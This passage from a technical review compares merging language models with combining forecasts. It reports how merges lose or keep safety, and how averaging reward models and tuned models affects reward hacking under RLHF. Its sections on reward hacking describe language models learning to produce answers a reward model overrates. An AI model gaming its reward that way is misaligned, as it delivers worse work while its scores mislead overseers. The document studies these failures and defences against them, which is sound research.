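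They set the coefficients in several ways. One was a grid search, which tried many settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy in the specialist's field. Another was an evolutionary search that used questions and answers written by the specialists. A third added safety data to that search, consisting of harmful questions from an uncensored model, each paired with a refusal from one of the members. The table shows these results for the merging method TIES, followed by a weighted parameter average whose coefficients depend on each member's loss on the same data.

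| Score (%) | Mistral pair: safety | Mistral pair: science accuracy | Llama pair: safety | Llama pair: biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| Mean of the two | 78.2 | 51.4 | 73.1 | 70.4 |
| TIES, grid search | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| TIES, domain data only | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| TIES, domain and safety data | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |
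| Weighted average, domain data only | 72.5 | 53.3 | 92.6 | 74.1 |
| Weighted average, domain and safety data | 74.4 | 53.2 | 94.1 | 74.0 |

Nine of the ten accuracy scores for merged models are higher than the better member's. None of the ten safety scores is.

The two pairs lost different amounts of safety. Every Llama merge was safer than the mean of its members, and with safety data, the TIES merge came within two points of Llama itself. The Mistral merges at best matched the mean. When its coefficients were fitted only on domain data, the Mistral TIES merge was 3.2 points less safe than the specialist, although that gap is only about two standard errors.

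A merge of three models gives clearer evidence that a merged model can be less safe than any of its members. Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH had safety scores of 91.6, 80.0 and 65.0. A TIES merge fitted on domain data scored 49.1, and adding safety data raised the score to 76.6, slightly below the members' mean of 78.9. Song and Zheng also warn that merged models can behave unsafely in ways none of their members did, so testing the members beforehand isn't enough.

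The loss of safety is also more serious than it looks from the percentages. A forecast that is too high can offset one that is too low, but a needless refusal doesn't undo a harmful answer. The risk also grows with repeated requests. If the outcomes are independent, someone who makes ten harmful requests has a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from Mistral and a 96% chance from the grid-searched merge.

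### Fitting only what the developer measures

Accuracy is a poor guide to which coefficients are safe. In the Llama pair, the three TIES merges differ by less than one point in accuracy but by 16 points in safety. A search that scores merges only on accuracy barely distinguishes among them, so the safety of the result is largely luck. For the same reason, making the merge safer reduced accuracy very little. Even a search that used only safety data produced a model with competitive accuracy in biology.

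Poor data explains part of the difference, however. The domain-only TIES merges scored below the grid-searched ones even on accuracy, so the specialists' own questions represented the benchmarks poorly. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced them with real biology questions, the domain-only merge's safety score rose from 79.8 to 89.7, about the same as with the grid search. Adding real safety data raised it to 96.2. Leaving safety out of the score lowered safety by about 6.5 points in this pair, and most of the remaining gap came from the quality of the domain data.

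Anyone who includes safety in the search must also choose how much weight to give it. In the main experiments, the domain loss had 0.3 times the weight of the safety loss. When the two losses had equal weight, safety fell from 96.0 to 88.9 and accuracy did not improve.

Forecasters rarely face this problem, because they usually fit coefficients to the same quantity they want to predict. The comparison doesn't include a plain equal average, so it doesn't show whether equal coefficients would have been safer than fitted ones.

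### Merging a model with its earlier version

The less safe model can also be a later version of the safe one. Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless material, such as doctor-patient conversations, can make it answer harmful requests more often. Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, averaged the versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues had used the same method to help image classifiers handle unfamiliar pictures.

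In their December 2024 preprint, Farn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on four tasks and chose the merging coefficient based only on task performance. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to none of the 520 instructions in AdvBench and to 1.2% of the 330 in HEx-PHI.

| Harmful answers (%) | AdvBench: fine-tuned | AdvBench: merged | HEx-PHI: fine-tuned | HEx-PHI: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
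| Medical assistance | 30.1 | 0.3 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Reasoning | 4.3 | 0.6 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Programming | 2.3 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Using software tools | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The merged models did their tasks at least as well as the fine-tuned ones. The medical result looks like a threshold effect. If safety changed linearly between the two versions, an equal mix would give harmful answers to about 15% of the AdvBench instructions, but the merged model did so for only 0.3%. The other results are closer to linear. For example, the merged reasoning model's 6.4% on HEx-PHI is not far below the halfway value of 8%.

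Choosing the coefficient by task performance worked here, but it isn't reliable. When Farn and colleagues used the same rule with two other merging methods, SLERP and DARE, the resulting medical models still gave harmful answers to 24.3% and 23.4% of the HEx-PHI instructions. Both models performed marginally better on the task than the plain average did, so a developer could not have detected the problem from the task score.

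A merged model can occasionally also be safer than its safest member. Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 5.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions before medical fine-tuning and 9.8% afterwards, but a merge of the two versions gave them to only 1.9%. With the smaller Gemma 2B, the merged model's rate was between those of its members.

### Keeping the safety training whole

An equal average of two models keeps only half of each task vector, and half of the safety training might not be enough for a refusal. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, instead added both task vectors in full, a method they call MergeAlign:

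merged parameters = θ₀ + τ_domain + τ_safety.

MergeAlign combined a medical version of Llama 3 with the general version trained to follow instructions safely. On 3,021 prompts, the medical model's answers were safe 67.8% of the time, the general model's 99.3% and the MergeAlign model's 99.7%. The MergeAlign model's medical accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 61.4% for the medical model. SLERP, which interpolates between the two models, gave safe answers 95.5% of the time. MergeAlign performed worse when either task vector was reduced below full strength.

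The method also worked on a finance model and a programming model, but it made a mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to parameter changes. The method may also depend on combining only two task vectors, since adding four in full seriously damaged Laya, the small question-answering model that Khan and colleagues studied.

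*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) merges only some layers to avoid weakening the specialist. It compares how fine-tuning changed each layer with the direction in which earlier safety training had moved that layer. Where the two differ too much, it averages the layer with the matching layer of a model trained on safe answers to harmful questions. The table shows results for models fine-tuned on school mathematics.

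| Score (%) | Llama 3.1: mathematics | Llama 3.1: harmful answers | Qwen 2.5: mathematics | Qwen 2.5: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.8 | 11.3 | 54.6 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 78.2 | 28.3 | 77.0 | 22.1 |
| All layers merged with the earlier version | 77.1 | 13.5 | 65.7 | 17.7 |
| Fine-tuned with safety examples mixed in | 77.4 | 12.5 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5 | 8.8 | 78.4 | 10.1 |

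SafeMERGE gave the fewest harmful answers without losing accuracy. Merging every layer with the earlier version, as Farn and colleagues propose, lowered Qwen's mathematics score by 11 points. This may not be a fair test of their method, because the formula that Djuhera and colleagues give for it adds half of the earlier model to the whole fine-tuned model, so the coefficients sum to 1.5 instead of one. SafeMERGE also used a model trained specifically for safety, which the merge with the earlier version did not.

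A plain weighted average was the most dependable method for the layers that were merged. DARE performed about as well, while TIES worked in one setting and failed in several others. Coefficients that summed to one generally worked better than those with a larger sum.

Developers who have the training data can also train one model on a mixture of safety and general examples. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) reports that merging separately trained models balanced safety and general performance better than mixing the data. The best all-round merging method reduced harm by 3.1% and improved general performance by 7.0% relative to mixing, but with Laya the order was reversed.

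### Refusing without recognising harm

A model can be safe in several ways, and merging may keep one and lose another. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They trained one to grade how harmful a medical request is, from 0 to 3, and the other to refuse harmful requests written to get around a model's safeguards. They then merged the two with equal coefficients.

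| Score (%) | Correct harm grades | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Equal average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |

The averaged model kept nearly all of the refusals, but it graded harm on a four-grade scale less accurately than random guessing would. Testing only refusals would have made this merge look successful. The model also refused almost a fifth of the harmless requests.

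Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the difference in length between the task vectors. The refusing model had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its task vector was four to five times as long in each layer, so it moved the plain average further. The two task vectors were almost at right angles rather than opposed.

To test this, the researchers retrained the refusing model on as many examples as the grading model. The equal average then refused only 58.8% of the harmful requests, but its grading accuracy was still just 10.5%, so unequal size cannot be the whole explanation. Refusing may survive at half strength more easily than choosing correctly among four grades. Separating the two explanations would require merging the original models with their task vectors scaled to equal length. The experiment also covers only one small model.

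### How much depends on the base model

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested more merges than the other studies. They added one of two task vectors to each of three base models, using four merging methods and five coefficients, for a total of 120 merged models. One task vector came from training in mathematics, and the other from a public version of the base model with its refusals removed. They tested each merged model on the same 400 harmful prompts and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges both rated it harmful.

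| Harmful answers (%) | Base model | Lowest with mathematics added | Highest with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 9 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 7 | 54 |

On the third base, Mistral, 48% of the answers were harmful before merging, and both task vectors raised this to between 51% and 65%. The merging method mattered much less. For a given base and task vector, the share of harmful answers differed by at most 3.5 percentage points across the four methods.

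Ma and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the apparent safety gains in Qwen and Llama from the mathematics training came mostly from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. The harmless task vector therefore seems to have done little damage to the two safer bases, but it made Mistral less safe. In the first study, the Mistral merges also lost more safety than the Llama merges. Ma and colleagues also found that scores on fixed prompts did not predict how well a merged model resisted deliberate attack.

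### What forecasters do with a bad member

Someone combining forecasts can exclude a bad forecaster, trim the most extreme forecasts, or take the median. A developer can exclude a model from a merge just as easily, and one building a greedy soup could test each candidate for safety as well as accuracy. But excluding a forecaster who is usually wrong loses little, while excluding an unsafe specialist loses the skill that may be the reason for the merge. SafeMERGE partly avoids this loss by replacing or diluting only the layers that look unsafe.

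Trimmed means and medians also have direct counterparts in model averaging. In federated learning, many devices train copies of one model and a server combines the copies. Some of the devices may be faulty or hostile. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) describes how the server can sort the copies' values for each parameter, then either drop the highest and lowest and average the rest, or take the median.

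These methods rely on most of the merged models being good. If safety training raised a parameter by 1 in one of three models and the parameter is unchanged in the other two, the mean keeps a third of the change and the median keeps none. A single safe model merged with several unsafe specialists is the outlier. With only two models, the median is the same as the mean.

There is a mathematical limit on how much bad members can distort a median of parameters, but it is very loose. The bound in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) contains the factor

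2(1 + B/(n − 2B)) · √d,

where B of the n members are bad and d is the number of parameters. With five members, the part before √d is 2.7 if one is bad and 6 if two are. For a model with a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000, so the bound is of little practical use.

TIES also trims, but it keeps the largest 20% of each model's parameter changes and discards the rest, according to *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*. A related method, Model Breadcrumbs, drops both the largest and the smallest changes. Both methods select changes by their size within one model, whereas a forecaster's trimmed mean drops forecasts that are far from the others.

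Combining models' outputs instead of their parameters allows a closer counterpart to the forecaster's median. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) considers a group of models in which some are unsafe and nobody knows which. Suppose two models give a harmful answer a probability of 0.1% and a third gives it 90%. The mean probability is about 30%, but the median is 0.1%.

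Their algorithm is a variation on this idea. It draws an answer from a randomly chosen model, then calculates the probability that each model gives that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest probabilities divided by the mean of all of them, where the user assumes that at least s of the models are safe. With s = 2, it would accept the harmful answer about 0.3% of the times it was drawn. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it gives no answer. The risk of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, so ten attempts in this example would limit the risk of that answer to 1%.

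The method requires running every model, and it often gives no answer if the safe models tend to word their answers differently. It also offers no protection when all the models answer a request harmfully. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends it by identifying models that are unsafe on a particular task and excluding them from the decision. A parameter average can't be checked this way in use, because it is a single network and produces no separate answers to compare.

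## Averaging models and reward models tuned on human preferences

Model merging most resembles forecast combination when all the models were trained for the same purpose, as reward models are. A reward model takes a request and an answer and scores the answer, with higher scores meant for answers that people prefer. Averaging the scores of several reward models is therefore ordinary forecast combination.

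Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which a person, or another AI model, has marked the better one. If y⁺ is the preferred answer to request x and y⁻ is the other, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where r is the score and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 2 means that the reward model gives the first answer an 88% chance of being preferred. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust a language model so that its answers score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

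At first the answers usually improve. Later the language model may begin reward hacking, which means it learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, such as needlessly long ones. The score then keeps rising while the answers get worse. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) traces reward hacking to noisy preference labels and to answers drifting away from those in the reward model's training data. The labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

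Training favours the answers that a reward model overrates, so its errors change which answers it has to score. Economic forecasters rarely have an equivalent problem, because their errors don't usually affect what they have to forecast next.

### How WARM averages reward models

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested WARM (weight averaged reward models) on text summarisation. Each reward model started from a language model already trained to write summaries, with a new final layer trained beforehand. The training runs used the preference data in different orders, with slightly different settings. In some experiments, they also started from different checkpoints of the summary training. The researchers then averaged the reward models' parameters with equal coefficients.

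Averaging two reward models barely improved accuracy. On 92,000 pairs of summaries written by unfamiliar models, the single reward models and the averages all picked the preferred summary about 76% of the time, and their accuracies differed by less than a percentage point.

The difference was much larger when the researchers used the reward models for reinforcement learning. According to an AI judge, the language model trained against an average of six reward models wrote the better summary in 79.4% of comparisons with a model trained against the best single reward model, and in 99.8% of comparisons with its starting model.

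The same model labelled the preference data and judged the outputs, so these win rates measure how well training captured that model's preferences. Ramé and colleagues cite evidence that such preferences correlate well with people's. They also took the WARM-trained model from the point in training where its win rate was the highest of any model they tested, so the 79.4% somewhat overstates its advantage.

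A separate, larger reward model scored the summaries to detect reward hacking. Its scores rose at first and then collapsed. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse, and averages of up to six also raised the peak. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

When the researchers averaged the predictions of two reward models instead of their parameters, reward hacking still began early and the summaries scored worse. They did not try averaging the predictions of more than two models because of the computation required.

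### Why averaging may remove label noise

Ramé and colleagues compared parameter averages with prediction averages by training reward models on data in which they had reversed 25% of the labels. The parameter average reproduced far fewer of the wrong labels than the prediction average. It was slightly less accurate on the correct training labels, but more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

The explanation uses a simplified network in which one layer detects features of an answer and the next decides how much each feature counts. Suppose only one of six models has learned a feature, perhaps a quirk of wording that fits some wrong labels. Averaging the models' predictions leaves that feature with 1/6 of its influence. Averaging their parameters reduces both the detector and the parameter that uses it to 1/6 of their strength, so the feature keeps only 1/36 of its influence.

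When a share p of a large number of models have learned a feature, averaging the models' predictions keeps a fraction p of the feature's influence, while averaging their parameters keeps a fraction p².

| Share of models that learned the feature | Influence in a prediction average | Influence in a parameter average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

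In a deeper network the power would be higher than two, which would suppress rare features even more. The derivation assumes that features don't overlap and that each model learns a feature either completely or not at all. Real networks fit these assumptions only loosely, but the suppression of rare features could explain why parameter averages sometimes beat prediction averages on unfamiliar data, which the error-cancelling theory doesn't explain.

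A parameter average suppresses features that few of the models have learned, whether harmful or useful, but it doesn't weaken a feature that every model has learned, even a misleading one. Ramé and colleagues give the example of summary length. If every reward model relies mainly on it, their average probably will too.

### Training against a shared error

Suppose each reward model's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.6 is shared by all the models and 0.4 is independent across them. Averaging six models reduces the variance to 0.6 + 0.4/6 = 0.67, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.6.

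When a developer trains a language model against the average, the shared error matters more than these figures suggest. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, a simple form of selection, shows why. If the answers' true quality also has a variance of 1, and quality and errors are independent and follow bell curves, the highest score will on average be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Quality, shared error and individual error each contribute to that score in proportion to their variance.

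| Reward models averaged | Error variance | True quality of the chosen answer | Overrating from shared error | Overrating from individual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.29 | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 2.51 | 1.51 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 2.56 | 1.54 | 0 |

Averaging improves the choice and removes most of the overrating from individual errors. But the overrating from shared error goes up, because shared error now accounts for more of the difference between high and low scores. In this example, choosing from more answers would still improve quality. Reinforcement learning can do worse, because it can lead to unusual answers with larger shared error.

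Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that combining the outputs of several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not end it, because all the reward models made similar errors. They also found that groups of reward models with different pretraining seeds generalised better than groups that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and that both did better than single reward models. WARM cannot use different pretraining seeds, because parameter averaging depends on shared pretraining.

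An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, looked at errors that reward models don't share, which are the kind averaging helps with most. Reward models that performed similarly on familiar data could score a trained language model's answers very differently. Even choosing the highest-scoring of several answers favoured ones on which the reward models were more likely to disagree.

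Someone who runs the reward models separately can also treat disagreement among them as a warning and lower the score of a disputed answer, which a parameter average doesn't allow. But losing this option may matter little, because Ramé and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein's group that a plain average of the scores often did about as well as more complex rules that account for uncertainty. Forecasters have also had trouble improving on the plain average.

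In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) also found that combining reward models helps. They used a larger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for people's judgement. Averaging also helped in the later WARM experiments, where it postponed the collapse but did not prevent it.

### Averaging the tuned models themselves

Developers can also average the language models that come out of RLHF. To limit reward hacking, they usually train these models to maximise

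reward − β × KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the starting model. If β is too small, the model soon learns to exploit the reward model. If it is too large, the model learns little.

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) used averaging to improve this trade-off in experiments with Google's Gemma 7B. It replaced the fixed reference with a running average of the model's own parameters. At each step, the new reference was 99% of the old one plus 1% of the current model, so it lagged about 100 steps behind. The penalty was therefore strict at first and loosened as training went on. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* also argues that a fixed reference keeps training from exploring enough.

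They then merged two models from separate runs, which differed only in the order of the prompts. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so a plain average would have been only 71% as long as each of them. The researchers used SLERP instead, which preserves the length. With equal shares and task vectors of equal length, it gives

merged parameters = θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂) / (2 cos(Ω/2)),

where Ω is the angle between the task vectors. This points in the same direction as the plain average but goes further. At right angles, each tuned model has a coefficient of 0.71 and the starting model has one of −0.41. The merged model earned a higher reward than either member, and a higher reward than the plain average, but it moved slightly further from the start in KL.

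Ramé and colleagues also tried the shrinkage rule from *Model Stock*, which treats the parts that the task vectors don't share as noise. When the task vectors are at right angles, the rule returns the starting model, and they report that it failed. The runs had evidently produced different changes that each raised the reward, and adding them together raised it more.

WARP does move back towards the starting model, but by an amount the developer chooses. Ramé and colleagues usually mixed 30% of the merged model with 70% of the starting model, because this reduced the KL by a larger proportion than the reward. If two task vectors are at right angles, the final mixture gives each tuned model a weight of about 0.21 and the starting model about 0.58. They then repeated the procedure from this mixture.

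The researchers tested the models by comparing their answers with those of Mixtral, a larger open model. They scored a slight preference as 0.5, a clear one as 1 and a strong one as 1.5, and made the score negative if Mixtral's answer was better.

| Model | Average preference over Mixtral |
|---|---|
| Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving reference | 0.07 |
| WARP, first round | 0.13 |
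| WARP, second round | 0.16 |
| WARP, third round | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth round | 0.17 |

Comparing one run with the first round comes closest to isolating the benefit of merging, though the first round used twice as much training. Progress stopped after the third round. The third-round model scored 66.8% on school mathematics, against 55.6% for the released Gemma, but the two models were trained differently, so the gap may not come from merging.

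All the WARP models learned from the same reward model, so its mistakes are an error they share, and averaging the language models may not cancel it. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model reflects people's preferences accurately only near the starting model. Combining WARP with an averaged reward model would reduce the mistakes specific to individual reward models but leave those they all share.

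*Rewarded soups*, an earlier method, averages language models tuned on different rewards to cover a range of preferences, since people disagree about what makes a good answer. A developer could train one model for brevity and another for detail, then choose coefficients that match its priorities, as with merged specialists. Changing the balance later would require no further training.

Song and Zheng call merging "a mainstream component of LLM development". Cohere reported averaging versions of Command A trained with different random seeds, but this did not help after preference training.

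### Fitted coefficients for preference-trained models

Equal coefficients make less sense when the averaged models come from different stages of training. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with 10% of the labels reversed. DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. After each round, they merged the current model with the earlier ones using fitted coefficients, and the merged model became the reference for the next round.

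To keep the fitting from choosing a single checkpoint, they added a term that rewards more even coefficients. The win rates below are against the model before preference training, and another AI model judged the outputs.

| Strength of the pull towards equal coefficients | Win rate on familiar data (%) | Win rate on other data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nearly all the weight on one checkpoint) | 63.0 | 57.1 |
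| 0.01 | 65.2 | 57.6 |
| 0.1 | 68.4 | 58.7 |
| 0.5 (nearly equal coefficients) | 64.8 | 57.3 |

A compromise between fitted and equal coefficients worked best, as shrinking towards equal coefficients often does in forecasting. Estimation error should have been small, since there were thousands of preference pairs for only a few coefficients, but fitting without the extra term did worse than nearly equal coefficients. One possible reason is that the fitting used noisy preference labels to choose a reference model, and the checkpoint that best fits those labels is not necessarily the best reference for further training. The evidence comes from one small model, and the gains on other data were modest.

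### Mixing a tuned model with its starting point

RLHF can make a model worse at tasks it could do before, a loss known as the alignment tax. Yong Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce it by mixing the parameters from before and after RLHF, as WiSE-FT does for image classifiers. According to Ramé and colleagues, Lin's group argues that mixing works by making the model's features more diverse.

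Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, point out that Lin's group measured the tax only by accuracy and by how well the model predicted held-out text. They also measure calibration, which tuning makes much worse. On a set of very difficult science questions, tuning raised the average confidence of Gemma 3 models from about 40% to more than 90%, without a matching improvement in accuracy.

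The table shows their results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Accuracy and calibration error are for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Calibration error is the typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points. A higher ToxiGen score means the model is safer.

| Share of the tuned model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Instructions followed (%) | ToxiGen score |
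|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 42.4 | 2 | 19 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1 | 27 | 48 | 43.3 |
| 70% | 43.2 | 35 | 55 | 54.6 |
| 90% | 41.4 | 43 | 76 | 58.2 |
| 100% (tuned model) | 39.8 | 53 | 77 | 86.4 |

An equal mixture was more accurate than either model and had half the tuned model's calibration error. Earlier soups of CLIP models improved accuracy but not calibration. Those soups mixed similarly trained models, whereas here one of the two models was already well calibrated.

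However, the equal mixture was much worse at following instructions and no safer than the base model on ToxiGen. Mixing in just 10% of the base model removed about two-thirds of the tuned model's advantage on ToxiGen but barely affected instruction following. With Qwen 2.5, the same 10% lowered the ToxiGen score from 82.8 to 58.1. A developer who checked only accuracy, calibration and instruction following would have missed this drop in safety.

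The fall in ToxiGen scores is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of toxic writing, but its creators built it for detecting hate speech. The Gemma base model and the three mixtures closest to it all scored exactly 43.2, which would be surprising if the score depended on freely written text but expected if these models gave the same answer to every question. The drop may therefore show that the mixtures became worse at recognising hate speech, rather than that they wrote more of it.

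Hu and colleagues argue that mixtures add no new danger because the base model is already public and no mixture is less safe than the base model, but their results don't fully support this. All nine Qwen mixtures scored slightly lower than the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. On a test of hazardous knowledge, all nine Gemma mixtures scored slightly higher than both the base and the tuned model. Mixing may therefore improve accuracy on dangerous subjects too.

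The argument also uses the wrong comparison for a developer with a product. A developer who would otherwise release the tuned model needs to know how much less safe the mixture is than that model. Mixing worked well for Farn and colleagues because their starting model had already been through safety training.

### Several preferences at once

A developer with separate data on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can train one model on all of it, or train several models and merge them. Jinluan Yang and colleagues compared these options in a 2025 paper, *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, which has the same main title as the 2024 study of safety and general performance. They started with versions of Llama 3 and Mistral that could already follow instructions, and used DPO to train five models from each on different kinds of preference data.

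Each score below is the average percentage gain over the starting model across the three aims. The row for the typical member shows the mean of the five models' scores.

| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Typical member | +4.2 | −0.8 |
| Best member | +9.7 | +0.4 |
| Equal average | +7.4 | 0.0 |
| Rewarded soup | +9.6 | −0.2 |
| Best data mixture | +10.2 | +1.5 |
| RESM (the researchers' own merging method) | +15.0 | +3.4 |

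The equal average beat the typical member but not the best one. Both it and the rewarded soup did worse than the best data mixture. RESM did best on both models. It breaks each layer's changes into separate components, discards the weaker ones, and reduces the overlap between what the models learned. Only some of the more elaborate merging methods therefore beat mixing data. In Cohere's experience, however, complexity brought no significant improvement.

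The combined score makes RESM's results on Llama look better for safety than they were. More than three-quarters of its 15% gain came from the harmlessness score, which combines a safety test with OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals. RESM made the model much more willing to answer harmless requests, raising its OR-Bench score from 27 to 69, but the safety score fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9.

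The equal average did better on that safety test, scoring 91.7 for Llama, where its members averaged 91.1, and 81.5 for Mistral, where they averaged 80.6. These gains are small, but merging can cause large losses in safety when one member is unsafe. For both Llama and Mistral, at least one member was still safer than the averaged model.
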